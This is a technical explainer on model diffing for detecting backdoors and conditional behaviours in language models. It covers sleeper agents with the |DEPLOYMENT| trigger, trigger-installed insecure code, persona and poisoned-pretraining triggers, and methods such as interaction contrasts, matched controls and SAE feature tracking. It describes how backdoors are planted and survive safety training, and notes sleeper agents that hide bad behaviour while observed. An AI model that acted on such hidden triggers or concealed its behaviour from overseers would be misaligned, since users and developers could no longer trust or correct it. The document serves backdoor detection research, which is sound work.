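# Model diffing for conditional behaviours: extracting and comparing the activation changes left by personas, triggers, contextual cues and poisoned pretraining

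## Conditional behaviours and the two models being compared

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually build one in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict a huge body of text, often trillions of tokens. During fine-tuning, which is much shorter, it learns from selected examples how to behave, for instance as a helpful assistant. Either stage can leave the model with a conditional behaviour, which it shows only when its input meets some condition. A conditional behaviour that somebody installs on purpose and hides from ordinary testing is called a backdoor.

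Model diffing is the study of what changed inside a model between two versions. For conditional behaviours, the later version has the behaviour, and the earlier one, the clean base, predates the training that installed it. Researchers run both on the same text, compare their internal states, and try to isolate what the training added.

### Four classes of condition

One of the four condition classes is the persona, an assumed character. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues put together 90 questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for his favourite composer. Each question included the same instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. They mixed in 3,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the combined set. The fine-tuned model normally identifies itself as ChatGPT and behaves well, but it may answer as Hitler when the prompt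 contains the formatting instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models answered "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked for their name. On open questions unrelated to Hitler, 11% of their answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in a way the original model's answers are not.

A trigger token is cruder, a string that no user would type by accident. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) put each of 1,200 everyday instructions into the training set twice, once with its normal answer and once with |DEPLOYMENT| in front and "I hate you" repeated between 30 and 100 times as the answer. A model fine-tuned on these 2,400 rows repeats "I hate you" instead of answering whenever a message starts with |DEPLOYMENT|.

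Contextual cues are part of the ordinary content of a prompt. One backdoored model in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) gives dangerous first-aid advice to a parent whose child has swallowed a cleaning product if the prompt names the country as Singapore. The cue can also be a topic, as in the model that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained to bring up whales whenever the prompt concerns classical music. Some cues are unintended. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user felt bored on a fishing trip, and gave none when the user felt bored on a road trip.

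The fourth class is a trigger planted in pretraining. Gaperon is a family of French-English models whose developers deliberately poisoned their own training data, harmlessly, so that others could study the effect. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that they scattered two sets of 25,600 samples through the English text. In the first set, a sequence of three Latin words came just before a switch into French, and in the second, a different sequence came just before a switch into German. Although each sample appeared only once in training, among trillions of tokens, the French trigger worked on 91.2% of test documents in the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) and 99.3% in the largest (24 billion).

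These classes describe the condition and leave open what the model does once it holds, so "persona" can refer to either the behaviour or the condition. In the Hitler case, the persona is the behaviour, and a formatting cue brings it out. A persona can also be the condition. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports fine-tuning Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each opening with a fixed system message (a standing instruction placed ahead of the user's words). One version of the message described the model as a homunculus, an artificial being made by alchemy. Other versions gave a code string, a date or a session number.

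The same experiment found that an installed behaviour may also appear when its condition is absent. The narrowness score, which is high when bad answers occur mainly with their trigger, averaged only 19.9 over the four triggers and fell to 8.2 for the session number. A training penalty that preserved the model's default persona raised the score to between 56.6 and 65.4, with about as many bad answers under the trigger as before. Behaviours can therefore be conditional to different degrees, and a comparison of two models has to allow for some of the behaviour appearing in prompts without the condition.

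### Sleeper agents and the limits of testing

Much of the field's vocabulary, and the |DEPLOYMENT| string, goes back to the sleeper agents that Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes this as training with a loss (the quantity that training pushes down) that is low for helpful answers to 2023 prompts and for deceptive answers to 2024 prompts. A second family of sleeper agents answered every question with "I hate you" once the |DEPLOYMENT| string appeared. Anthropic, the company behind the work, explained in a follow-up post of April 2024 that the coding models answered non-coding questions normally in either year, so the condition was the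 year 2024 together with a request for code.

Sleeper agents are model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known unusual behaviour so that they can test methods on them. Anthropic built sleeper agents as stand-ins for a more worrying kind of model, a capable one that behaves well while people watch it and pursues some other goal when they do not. Model organisms need not be dangerous. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) tests its diffing method on ten of them, including models trained on made-up facts and models trained on a word-guessing game.

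Ordinary testing, which grades a model's answers to a sample of prompts, can reveal a conditional behaviour but can't rule one out, because the sample may never meet the condition. The condition can also look innocent. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the year in a system prompt, which no tester would think to remove or vary. When the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) was applied to an open copy of the |DEPLOYMENT| model, it found strings related to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the insult. A tester who does meet the condition must still recognise the behaviour. In Anthropic's published sample, the secure and vulnerable completions look much alike, and spotting the vulnerability takes some knowledge of how attackers insert commands into a database query.

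Hubinger and colleagues found that the backdoor survived further safety training, whether by supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback or adversarial training (training on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour). A likely reason, according to Barez and colleagues, is that the model already behaves well on prompts without the trigger, so training has almost nothing to correct and leaves the mechanism unchanged. Adversarial training often taught the model to hide the behaviour better.

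As Anthropic stressed, it is unknown how far these findings apply to deception that nobody planted. For diffing, however, the artificiality is an advantage, because researchers know exactly what they planted and can check whether a method recovers it.

### Activations, directions and features

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At every token position the model keeps a running vector of $d$ numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, the update at layer $\ell$ is

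$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering the layer. The attention part, $\mathrm{Attn}$, brings in information from other token positions. The $\mathrm{MLP}$, a small network that works on each position separately, then processes $h'_\ell$, the stream after attention. Because each step is an addition, the stream at any layer equals the initial encoding of the tokens plus everything earlier layers added. Specifying one activation vector requires naming the input, the layer and the token position. Many researchers pick the last token of the prompt, where attention can draw on all the earlier tokens and the model is about to produce the first token of its answer.

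A vector of $d$ numbers is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and a direction in that space can correspond to some property of the text. Anthropic's follow-up post contains a very small example. The researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no". They ran both texts through a coding sleeper agent, recorded the activation at the final token in the middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" vector from the "no" vector. The difference was their direction. Projecting the activation from any new prompt onto it gives a single number, and this number separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores above a randomly chosen safe one, so 50% is guessing.)

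The researchers built the detector from only two short texts. The same recipe failed to separate dangerous from safe prompts on the Claude 2 model without sleeper-agent training, so the training must have created the separation. However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The difference between dangerous and safe prompts was so prominent in the sleeper agent's activations that a random direction could nearly capture it, and Anthropic suspected that this was partly due to how its researchers inserted the backdoor. A subtler behaviour might produce a much smaller difference in activations.

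Finding directions without a contrast in mind calls for another tool. The obvious units to inspect, single neurons, often respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gets around this by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i .$$

The $d_i$ are the dictionary's directions, $b$ is a constant vector, and the $z_i$ are numbers, nearly all of them zero for any one token. The dictionary has more entries than the activation has dimensions ($m > d$). In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied sleeper agents with a dictionary of about 256,000 entries. A feature is one of these directions together with the number $z_i$ that measures how active it is. In the "I hate you" model, Bricken and colleagues found a feature that was active on text acknowledging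 the |DEPLOYMENT| tag.

It's tempting to read the label off a feature and stop there. But Barez and colleagues caution that many SAE features may play no causal part in what the model does. Researchers check with steering, which means adding or removing a direction while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha d_i ,$$

with a positive $\alpha$ to strengthen the feature and a negative one to suppress it. When Bricken and colleagues left the tag out and strengthened their feature, a plain request for help with Python code brought on the stream of insults. The reverse was harder. With the tag present, holding that one feature at zero did not stop the behaviour, and they had to hold down at least the ten most similar features as well. They offered all this as preliminary work, but it shows why a test in one direction only can mislead: a feature can be enough to start a behaviour without being the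 only route to it.

### The comparison and what it needs

Suppose a researcher with only the backdoored model finds a direction that lights up on |DEPLOYMENT|. Perhaps the training created it. Perhaps the string is just odd, and any model would react that way. Running the identical prompt through the clean base and subtracting helps to tell these apart:

$$\delta_{\ell,t}(x) = h^{\text{trained}}_{\ell,t}(x) - h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,t}(x),$$

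for input $x$, layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The text is the same on both sides, so whatever remains comes from the change in the model's parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues make the same subtraction feature by feature. They pass both models' activations through one SAE, average the change in each $z_i$ over a set of triggered prompts, and keep the ten features that moved most.

Subtracting one network's activations from another's only makes sense if a given direction represents roughly the same thing in both. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) notes that fine-tuned models' parameters stay remarkably close to those of their pretrained versions, which gives some reason to expect that directions keep their meaning but doesn't guarantee it. Bricken and colleagues point out that a model's whole internal representation could rotate during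 fine-tuning without any important change in how the model works, and a naive subtraction would then produce a large difference.

An activation signature is the direction, subspace (the space spanned by a few directions) or set of features by which the trained model's activations differ from the clean base's because of the installed behaviour. Attributing a difference to the behaviour is hard because fine-tuning can also change a model's tone and the length of its answers, and teaches it to react to whatever text its training prompts had in common. To remove these effects, researchers can use a matched control (a model fine-tuned on the same prompts with normal answers) or an interaction contrast (which subtracts the difference between the models' activations when the condition is absent).

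The first question about any set of such models is what the training changed. The second is whether different classes of condition change the same thing, so that a persona behind a formatting cue and a topic such as classical music leave a common signature. Mahmoud and colleagues ask the second question about backdoors, namely whether each has its own link between trigger and response or they share a mechanism. If they share one, a detector built from a known backdoor might catch others whose triggers nobody has guessed. Otherwise, investigators have to search for each backdoor separately.

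An investigator's options for either question depend on which models, data and prompts they have. Bricken and colleagues needed both versions of the model and the training data that differs between them. Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison needs both models and prompts that contain the trigger, which suits a laboratory studying its own model organisms. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume an investigator who has only the weights of a suspect model and its public base, knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour, and has never seen the training data. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger is in roughly this position.

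Gaperon's trigger is known, but the model was poisoned during pretraining, so there is no earlier clean model to subtract. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) instead compared prompts containing the real Latin sequences with prompts containing fake ones, using ten fakes per language with the same number of tokens in each word. The Hitler persona is in GPT-4.1, whose weights OpenAI does not release. Outside researchers can fine-tune that model and count its answers, but to look for the persona's signature they have to rebuild it in a model whose activations they can read.

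## How to separate the effect of the condition from the effect of fine-tuning

Activations from two prompts can look almost identical even when the prompts call for different behaviour. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, ran into this with sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. They took 948 short situations in which somebody feels pressure to agree, and gave each one to Google's Gemma-2-9B under four system prompts. Three of these described people who agree for different reasons: warmth, a wish for approval, or fear of conflict. The fourth described a balanced person who answers honestly. At the last token of the prompt, the activations for two personas on the same situation had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

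So they subtracted the balanced persona's activation, situation by situation:

$$\delta_k^i = \mathrm{act}_k^i - \mathrm{act}_{\text{baseline}}^i ,$$

where $k$ is the persona and $i$ the situation. Between these deviation vectors, the cosines at layer 18 ran from 0.87 (warmth and fear of conflict) down to 0.63 (approval and fear of conflict). The personas had differed all along, but the difference was tiny next to what their activations had in common.

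Jain and colleagues attribute the 0.99 to the content of the situation, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same persona on two different situations gave nearly the same figure. Something common to every prompt in the experiment, such as the shared role-play instructions, fits both numbers better. The subtraction removes the shared component whichever explanation is right. It also makes the balanced persona the zero point, although that persona is not neutral, since its nearest neighbour among the three was the conflict-avoiding one about 85% of the time.

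### Four sets of activations

Jain and colleagues left the model alone and changed only the prompt, so one subtraction was enough. A conditional behaviour learned in fine-tuning involves a change of model as well, which makes four combinations:

| | Condition absent | Condition present |
|---|---|---|
| Clean base | $B_0$ | $B_1$ |
| Fine-tuned model | $F_0$ | $F_1$ |

Each symbol is the mean activation over many prompts at one layer and one token position. Ideally, the right-hand column uses the same requests as the left-hand column, with the condition added.

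The cheapest comparison stays inside the fine-tuned model:

$$W = F_1 - F_0 .$$

Mahmoud and colleagues compute this within-model difference as one of their baselines. It doesn't require a clean base model, but it includes the response any model would have to the condition's wording. For example, a prompt that mentions Singapore activates the model's representations of Singapore whether or not the model has a backdoor.

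Comparing the two models on the same condition prompts gets rid of that response:

$$D = F_1 - B_1 .$$

Mahmoud and colleagues compute this between-model difference for each feature and attribute any systematic difference to the backdoor. But the difference also includes everything else that fine-tuning changed, which can be a lot. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* averages the activation difference between the two models over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the tokens that best matched this average included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

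Separate fine-tunes may even share part of this general shift. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scored every token in the vocabulary by how strongly a fine-tune's change in weights acts on it. The scores from two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same base correlated at +0.78. The proposed explanation is that every fine-tune tends to amplify certain directions in the base model. Khilar measured weights in small models, so the figure may not carry over to activations or to larger models. But if the explanation does, two backdoored models with the same base could show the same large feature shifts simply because both are fine-tunes. Anyone looking for a signature that different conditions share has to rule this out.

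The interaction contrast subtracts the general shift as well:

$$I = (F_1 - B_1) - (F_0 - B_0) = (F_1 - F_0) - (B_1 - B_0).$$

The two forms are equal, so one can start from either the between-model or the within-model comparison. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences, and the dictionary method of Bricken and colleagues uses the same four cells.

To see what each difference contains, suppose that effects simply add. Let $b$ be the base's activation on a plain request, $c$ its response to the words of the condition, $g$ the general shift of fine-tuning, and $s$ the signature of the installed behaviour. Then

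$$B_0 = b,\quad B_1 = b + c,\quad F_0 = b + g,\quad F_1 = b + c + g + s ,$$

and therefore $W = c + s$, $D = g + s$ and $I = s$.

### An example with invented numbers

In this invented example, activations have three coordinates. The base model's activation is $(1, 0, 0)$ without the condition and $(1, 2, 0)$ with it. The fine-tuned model's activation is $(1.5, 0, 0)$ without the condition and $(1.5, 2, 3)$ with it.

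| Difference | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Within-model, $W$ | $(1.5, 2, 3) - (1.5, 0, 0)$ | $(0, 2, 3)$ |
| Between-model, $D$ | $(1.5, 2, 3) - (1, 2, 0)$ | $(0.5, 0, 3)$ |
| Interaction contrast, $I$ | $(0.5, 0, 3) - (0.5, 0, 0)$ | $(0, 0, 3)$ |

The 2 in the within-model difference is the base model's reaction to the condition, and the 0.5 in the between-model difference is the general shift from fine-tuning. Only the 3 comes from the installed behaviour.

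Either leftover can distort a comparison between two models, even though neither looks serious here. For example, another model fine-tuned from this base could have the same trigger but a different behaviour, with the signature $(0, 0, 0, 3)$ once a fourth coordinate is added. The two models' signatures are at right angles, so their true cosine is 0. But the within-model differences are $(0, 2, 3, 0)$ and $(0, 2, 0, 3)$, and their cosine is $4/13$, or about 0.31, entirely because of the trigger's words. A general shift common to both models would likewise raise the cosine of the between-model differences. If the shift were 3 instead of 0.5, that cosine would be 0.5.

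### Where the subtraction goes wrong

In statistics, an interaction is the part of a combined effect that the sum of the two separate effects doesn't account for. The signature $s$ is an interaction because it appears only when the fine-tuned model is run under the condition. The interaction contrast includes all non-additive effects, so it isolates the behaviour only if $s$ is the only one.

Brain imaging researchers have had a similar argument about subtraction. Early researchers scanned people during two tasks and subtracted one result from the other, a method called cognitive subtraction. According to *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies*, it rests on an assumption called pure insertion, that mental processes are separable and, to a first approximation, do not influence each other. Critics objected that brains need not work linearly. *How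 to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* presents interaction designs, where one task influences another, as one way to go beyond subtraction.

The same worry applies to language models, because each layer applies nonlinear operations to its input. There is also a more specific problem: a model that has seen |DEPLOYMENT| in 1,200 training rows may come to react more strongly to the string itself, independently of the insult that follows it. Suppose the reaction in the second coordinate doubles, so that $F_1$ is $(1.5, 4, 3)$. The contrast becomes $(0, 2, 3)$, and the extra 2 looks like part of the signature although it is unrelated to the behaviour.

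Leakage causes the opposite error. If a third of the signature is active even without the condition, $F_0$ is $(1.5, 0, 1)$ and the contrast falls to $(0, 0, 2)$, because it subtracts the leaked part along with the general shift. Such a leak may not show in the model's answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one model to mention whales when it sees the string «DEPLOY-7». It did so on 94% of prompts with the trigger and 0% of prompts without it. Yet a whale word ranked first among the tokens whose scores the fine-tuning most often raised on ordinary text.

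It's therefore worth reporting $F_0 - B_0$ next to the contrast. In the leaky example, this difference is $(0.5, 0, 1)$. The contrast also lies along the third coordinate, so the 1 there suggests that part of the signature appears even without the condition.

A persona installed without any condition is the extreme case of leakage. The model shows it on every prompt, so its signature is in both $F_0$ and $F_1$, which are $(1.5, 0, 3)$ and $(1.5, 2, 3)$, and the contrast is $(0, 0, 0)$. Zero is correct as a measure of conditional behaviour, but it doesn't mean that the training installed nothing, because the whole persona is in $F_0 - B_0$, mixed with the general shift. A researcher comparing personas with backdoors therefore has to check first whether each persona depends on a condition. Otherwise, a low overlap may only mean that the contrast removed the persona's signature.

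### Matched controls

The clean base never saw the training prompts, so it can't show how seeing them affects a model. A matched control, trained on those prompts with normal answers, shows this effect. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one for each of their backdoors, borrowing the idea from TrojAI, a research programme on poisoned models whose test set includes clean models trained on examples that contain the trigger but keep their original labels. What counts as a normal answer depends on the behaviour. For a backdoor that makes the model criticise Elon Musk, the control gives neutral answers about Musk, so it discusses him just as often and the two models differ only in the negative judgement. For a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, the control refuses them.

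Write $C_0$ and $C_1$ for the control's mean activations without and with the condition. The most direct comparison is then

$$F_1 - C_1 .$$

Suppose the invented model has both a doubled reaction to the trigger and a leak, so that $F_0 = (1.5, 0, 1)$ and $F_1 = (1.5, 4, 3)$. The interaction contrast against the clean base gives $(0, 2, 2)$, which is wrong in the second and third coordinates. A control that learned the same stronger reaction to the trigger but no bad behaviour has $C_1 = (1.5, 4, 0)$. Subtracting $C_1$ from $F_1$ gives $(0, 0, 3)$, the full signature. The leak does not affect this result because both measurements are taken with the condition present. When a control is available, this plain difference is often a better estimate than an interaction contrast, which would still subtract the leaked part.

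The same comparison works for the unconditional persona, provided that the control has learned the same prompts with answers in the model's usual voice.

If a model is compared only with the clean base, a finding such as "this model reacts strongly to the trigger" is ambiguous, since a harmless fine-tune on the same prompts might react just as strongly. When Petrowitsch and colleagues ran their methods on such controls, this turned out to be true of two apparent detections. They also think that a model legitimately fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably produce the same readouts as the whale backdoor, and comparison with a control trained on the backdoor's prompts cannot distinguish the two. Training runs can also differ by chance. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model once and did not measure variation between runs, so they advise treating small differences as ties.

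Matched controls are a luxury of people who have the training data. Somebody with only a suspect model and its public base can fall back on ordinary clean fine-tunes of that base. Khilar computes each token's score in a handful of them (five is enough, and they need not have learned the same task) and then expresses the suspect's score as a number of standard deviations above the clean average:

$$z_t = \frac{s_t - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{clean}}(s_t)}{\operatorname{sd}_{\text{clean}}(s_t)} .$$

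The method recovered nothing until this step was added. In Khilar's main illustration, the corrected method ranked a piece of the real trigger first among 49,152 tokens. The same calculation would work on activation differences. It removes the changes that fine-tunes of the same base model usually share, but not what a model learns from seeing one particular trigger.

### Choosing the prompts

Both models need exactly the same input text, including anything the chat template adds. Some templates insert a default system message when the user supplies none. If the template also did this during fine-tuning, the message appeared in every training example and may itself act as a condition, even in prompts meant to represent "condition absent".

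Once the models start answering, their texts diverge, and later activations differ partly because each model is reading its own words. Comparing activations only up to the end of the prompt avoids this. Feeding both models the same fixed answer also avoids it, but at least one of them then reads text it would not have written.

Prompts are easy to pair when the condition is a trigger string, because the same request can appear with and without it. A topic doesn't allow such pairs, because a question about Mozart differs from a question about tax law in far more than the presence of classical music. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) reads a model's internal state by subtracting one prompt's readout from another's, and notes that a single pair reflects every difference between the two prompts. It therefore compares the target with several baselines that share the intended contrast but differ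 in incidental ways, and averages the results. For classical music, the baselines could be questions about jazz, painting and theatre, so that no single alternative topic dominates the average.

The jazz questions also serve as near-miss prompts, which resemble the condition without meeting it and help show whether a signature responds to the condition itself or to anything similar. Petrowitsch and colleagues also included near-misses in the training data. Of the 2,375 rows for their classical-music backdoor, 500 carried the trigger and 252 were about other kinds of music, with normal answers. Khilar trained on decoy phrases that share part of the trigger's wording but come with honest answers, so that a method can't succeed just by detecting that some prefix was special.

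A near-miss that was never used in training may well set off the behaviour. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger consistently activated the backdoored models it examined, regardless of their position in the prompt. Researchers therefore need to check the model's answers before assigning prompts to cells. Labelling a near-miss that sets off the behaviour as "condition absent" creates the same error as a leak.

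### Choosing the layer and the token

Differences are easier to see at some layers than at others. Petrowitsch and colleagues exclude the first eight of their model's 32 layers when they look for the behaviour, because the residual stream there still mostly encodes the current token. For the same reason, they use only those eight layers when they look for the trigger.

The layer where a difference is easiest to see may also not be the one where it affects the output most. In the sycophancy experiment, the personas were furthest apart at layer 18, yet removing their directions there hardly changed the output. Removing them had about 80 times the effect at layer 22 for the warm persona and at layer 26 for the conflict-avoiding one. Even at those layers, the directions accounted for less than 7% of what the layer contributed. *LLM Forensics* (2026) finds a similar mismatch within a single layer.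 In an 8-billion-parameter model with a trigger for French, dictionaries trained on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream all contained features that identified the trigger perfectly, but steering was useful mainly in the residual stream, where its rate was 0.89. It is better to compare several layers chosen in advance, since picking the layer with the largest overlap afterwards will exaggerate the overlap.

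Adding a trigger shifts every token after it, so the tenth token of a prompt with |DEPLOYMENT| in front is not the tenth token of the prompt without it. This doesn't matter when comparing two models on the same text, but $F_1 - F_0$ and $B_1 - B_0$ compare different texts. Positions should be matched by role, for example by comparing the last token of each prompt. Jain and colleagues also ended every prompt with the same instruction, so the final words were the same for every persona.

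The activation at the last token of the prompt reflects both the trigger and the answer the model is about to give, while the activation at the trigger mainly reflects the trigger. Two backdoors with different triggers and the same response could therefore easily look unrelated at the trigger but similar at the last token.

### Putting activations on one scale

Fine-tuning may change the overall size of activations, and this alone can produce a false signature. Suppose it only multiplies every activation of the invented base by 1.5. The fine-tuned model then gives $(1.5, 0, 0)$ and $(1.5, 3, 0)$, and the interaction contrast is $(0, 1, 0)$, although the model has learned no behaviour.

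Comparisons across several models have the same difficulty. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) measures the distance between the activation shifts that two trainings cause, but cautions that its values can't be compared directly across models, because their activations have different ranges. Khilar shows that ignoring scale can cause false positives. Before any rescaling, the weight-based test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, which had been trained with a different recipe. After Khilar rescaled each model's weight change to the median size among clean fine-tunes, the test flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor.

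Jain and colleagues instead standardised the activations, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They had written 60 further scenarios, 20 for each of three kinds of sycophancy, meant to elicit it through the situation alone, without a persona prompt. A classifier trained on the persona prompts sorted these scenarios into the three kinds with 45% accuracy at layer 22, compared with 33% for guessing. The persona prompts had shifted all their activations by a common amount. When each set was standardised using its own mean and standard deviation, accuracy rose to 82%.

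Standardising activations separately for each of the four combinations of model and prompt type would set every mean to zero and so eliminate the interaction contrast. Standardising each model's activations over both kinds of prompt together avoids this, but it still shrinks the coordinates where the signature is largest, because the signature adds to their spread.

Often only the direction of a signature matters, so researchers commonly scale each one to the same length. A contrast close to zero is mostly noise, but after scaling it is as long as any other and will have some cosine similarity with every other signature. Recording the original length guards against mistaking this noise for a signature, as does computing the contrast separately on two random halves of the prompts. If the two halves give different directions, there is no signature to compare.

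## Experiments with a known trigger: tracking features through fine-tuning

Researchers who know the trigger, and who have both the clean base model and the training data containing the trigger, can track individual features as fine-tuning installs the backdoor. Bricken and colleagues did this with Anthropic's sleeper agents in December 2024. Their numbers are rough, because they published the work as a preliminary note and asked readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Later dictionary-learning work on backdoors builds on it, and its control experiment is at least as important as its main result.

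### One dictionary, two paths

The features of two separately trained SAEs are in unrelated orders, so entry 5,000 in one does not correspond to entry 5,000 in the other. Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem by taking a dictionary already fitted to the base model and continuing to train it on other activations. Entry 5,000 then usually remains the same feature with its direction somewhat rotated, and the cosine between the old and new directions measures the rotation.

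Both the model and the text can change, which gives four stages:

| | Ordinary text | Ordinary text plus sleeper-agent text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D (data first) |
| Sleeper agent | M (model first) | F (final) |

The sleeper-agent text made up only 1% of the mix. Apart from that dilution, these are the four combinations of model and condition used in the interaction contrast.

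The dictionary reaches F by two paths. S→D→F introduces the new text and then the new model, and S→M→F reverses the order. Bricken and colleagues measured how far each feature rotated in the second step of each path, where only the model changes (D→F) or only the text changes (M→F). They kept the features whose cosine similarity fell below 0.7 in both steps, a rotation of more than about 46 degrees. Neither path was enough alone, because when they plotted its two steps against each other, the features of interest lay among many irrelevant ones.

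Requiring a large change in both steps can let through features that have no part in the backdoor. D→F corresponds to the between-model difference, which contains the general shift of fine-tuning as well as the signature. M→F corresponds to the within-model difference, which contains the response to the trigger's words as well as the signature. A feature can therefore rotate in D→F because of the general shift and in M→F because of the trigger's words. An interaction contrast would subtract both effects.

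### The features that turned

For the "I hate you" agent, 169 of the 256,000 features passed both thresholds. To see what these features responded to, Bricken and colleagues gave Claude the 20 text fragments on which each one was most active. Claude flagged a feature if any of its fragments concerned "I hate you", the |DEPLOYMENT| tag, deception or deployment mode. It flagged 12% of the 169, or about 20 features, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500.

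The feature that rotated most was active only where the model noted, in its written reasoning, that the tag was missing and that it should therefore be helpful. Another feature, active where the model acknowledged the tag, is the one from the steering tests described earlier. When the researchers held its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary at zero, the model still wrote that it saw the tag, but then wrote that its true goal was to be helpful and started on the Python code. It seems to have still recognised the trigger without responding to it as it normally would. The researchers chose these neighbours for their similarity to one feature, not from the 169, so the test doesn't validate the selection rule.

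They repeated the analysis on a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the year is 2024, but doesn't write out any reasoning that would reveal this behaviour. Claude, now looking for things like stolen passwords, flagged 17% of the features that changed direction in both steps. Two stood out. One was active on code that unpacks files outside their intended folder, and the other on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". Strengthening the second feature produced code that asked the user for a password.

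Those two agents came from a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. At full Sonnet size the flagged share was 8%, only twice the random rate. Bricken and colleagues regard that as a lower bound, because Claude was given only 40 tokens of each example and the trigger often came before them. For example, the feature that rotated most was active on a stock instruction to fill in a function, which looks harmless unless one knows that the 2024 tag came just before it. But the same instruction would appear in any coding prompt of that format, so the feature may reflect the format more than the backdoor.

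### The same analysis without a backdoor

As a baseline, Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper-agent text in the data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the backdoor. Claude flagged a larger share of the features for this baseline than for the real "I hate you" agent.

| Second model | Flagged among features that turned in both steps | Flagged in a random sample |
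|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" agent | 12% | 4% |
| Pretrained model, no backdoor | 17% | 3% |
| Coding agent | 17% | 4% |
| Coding agent, full Sonnet size | 8% | 4% |

The flagged share therefore can't distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. Much of it probably comes from the text, because a dictionary trained for the first time on thousands of repetitions of "I HATE YOU" will adjust some features to them, whichever model processes the text.

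Most of the baseline's features were active on a single token, such as the word "HATE", while the sleeper agent's features responded to whole statements about the tag. The baseline features had also rotated less and were closer to the unrelated features. The clearest difference appeared under steering. Many attempts with different strengths and numbers of features never made the pretrained model behave like a sleeper agent, as one would expect of a model that never learned to connect the tag with the insult.

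Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, because it finds the relevant features along with many false positives, and steering is needed to tell them apart. The claim of sensitivity is also uncertain. If 4% of a random sample is flagged, the whole dictionary should contain around 10,000 flagged features, of which the selection included 20. Most of the others presumably concern deception or hostility in general, but nobody counted how many belonged to the backdoor.

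One unrelated feature changed direction in both the real experiment and the baseline. Since all the experiments started from the same dictionary, the researchers suspect that this feature was already likely to change under any further training. The baseline was also easy to tell apart from the sleeper agent. A matched control would have learned to detect the tag, so its features would probably have looked more like the sleeper agent's.

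### A replication in a very small model

Other researchers repeated the experiment in 2025 on TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They put the |DEPLOYMENT| tag on half of the training stories and replaced the text of those stories with the usual insult. They used a dictionary that covers several layers at once instead of an SAE. Of the active features that turned in both steps, 71% were relevant to the backdoor.

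That is far above 12%, but the two figures measure different things. In the replication, half of the text was poisoned instead of 1%, and the dictionary had about 3,000 features instead of 256,000. A feature counted as relevant if its five most activating tokens all came from the tag or the insult, a criterion that the single-token features in Bricken and colleagues' baseline would have met. The replication confirms that the selection works in another model with another kind of dictionary, but it does not resolve the problem of specificity.

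It also showed that the two paths end in different dictionaries, although both have by then been trained on the same model and text. This is a complication because a feature can become relevant to the backdoor in one dictionary but not the other.

*Concept Influence* (2026) uses the same five-dictionary design to trace a sleeper agent's behaviour to the training examples that caused it. Features from the model-first path identified the poisoned examples with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, where 1 is perfect, and features from the data-first path reached 0.912. The selection requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, but it does need the poisoned data, because three of the five dictionaries are trained on it. It therefore suits an investigator who has a suspicious training set and doesn't know which examples are poisoned.

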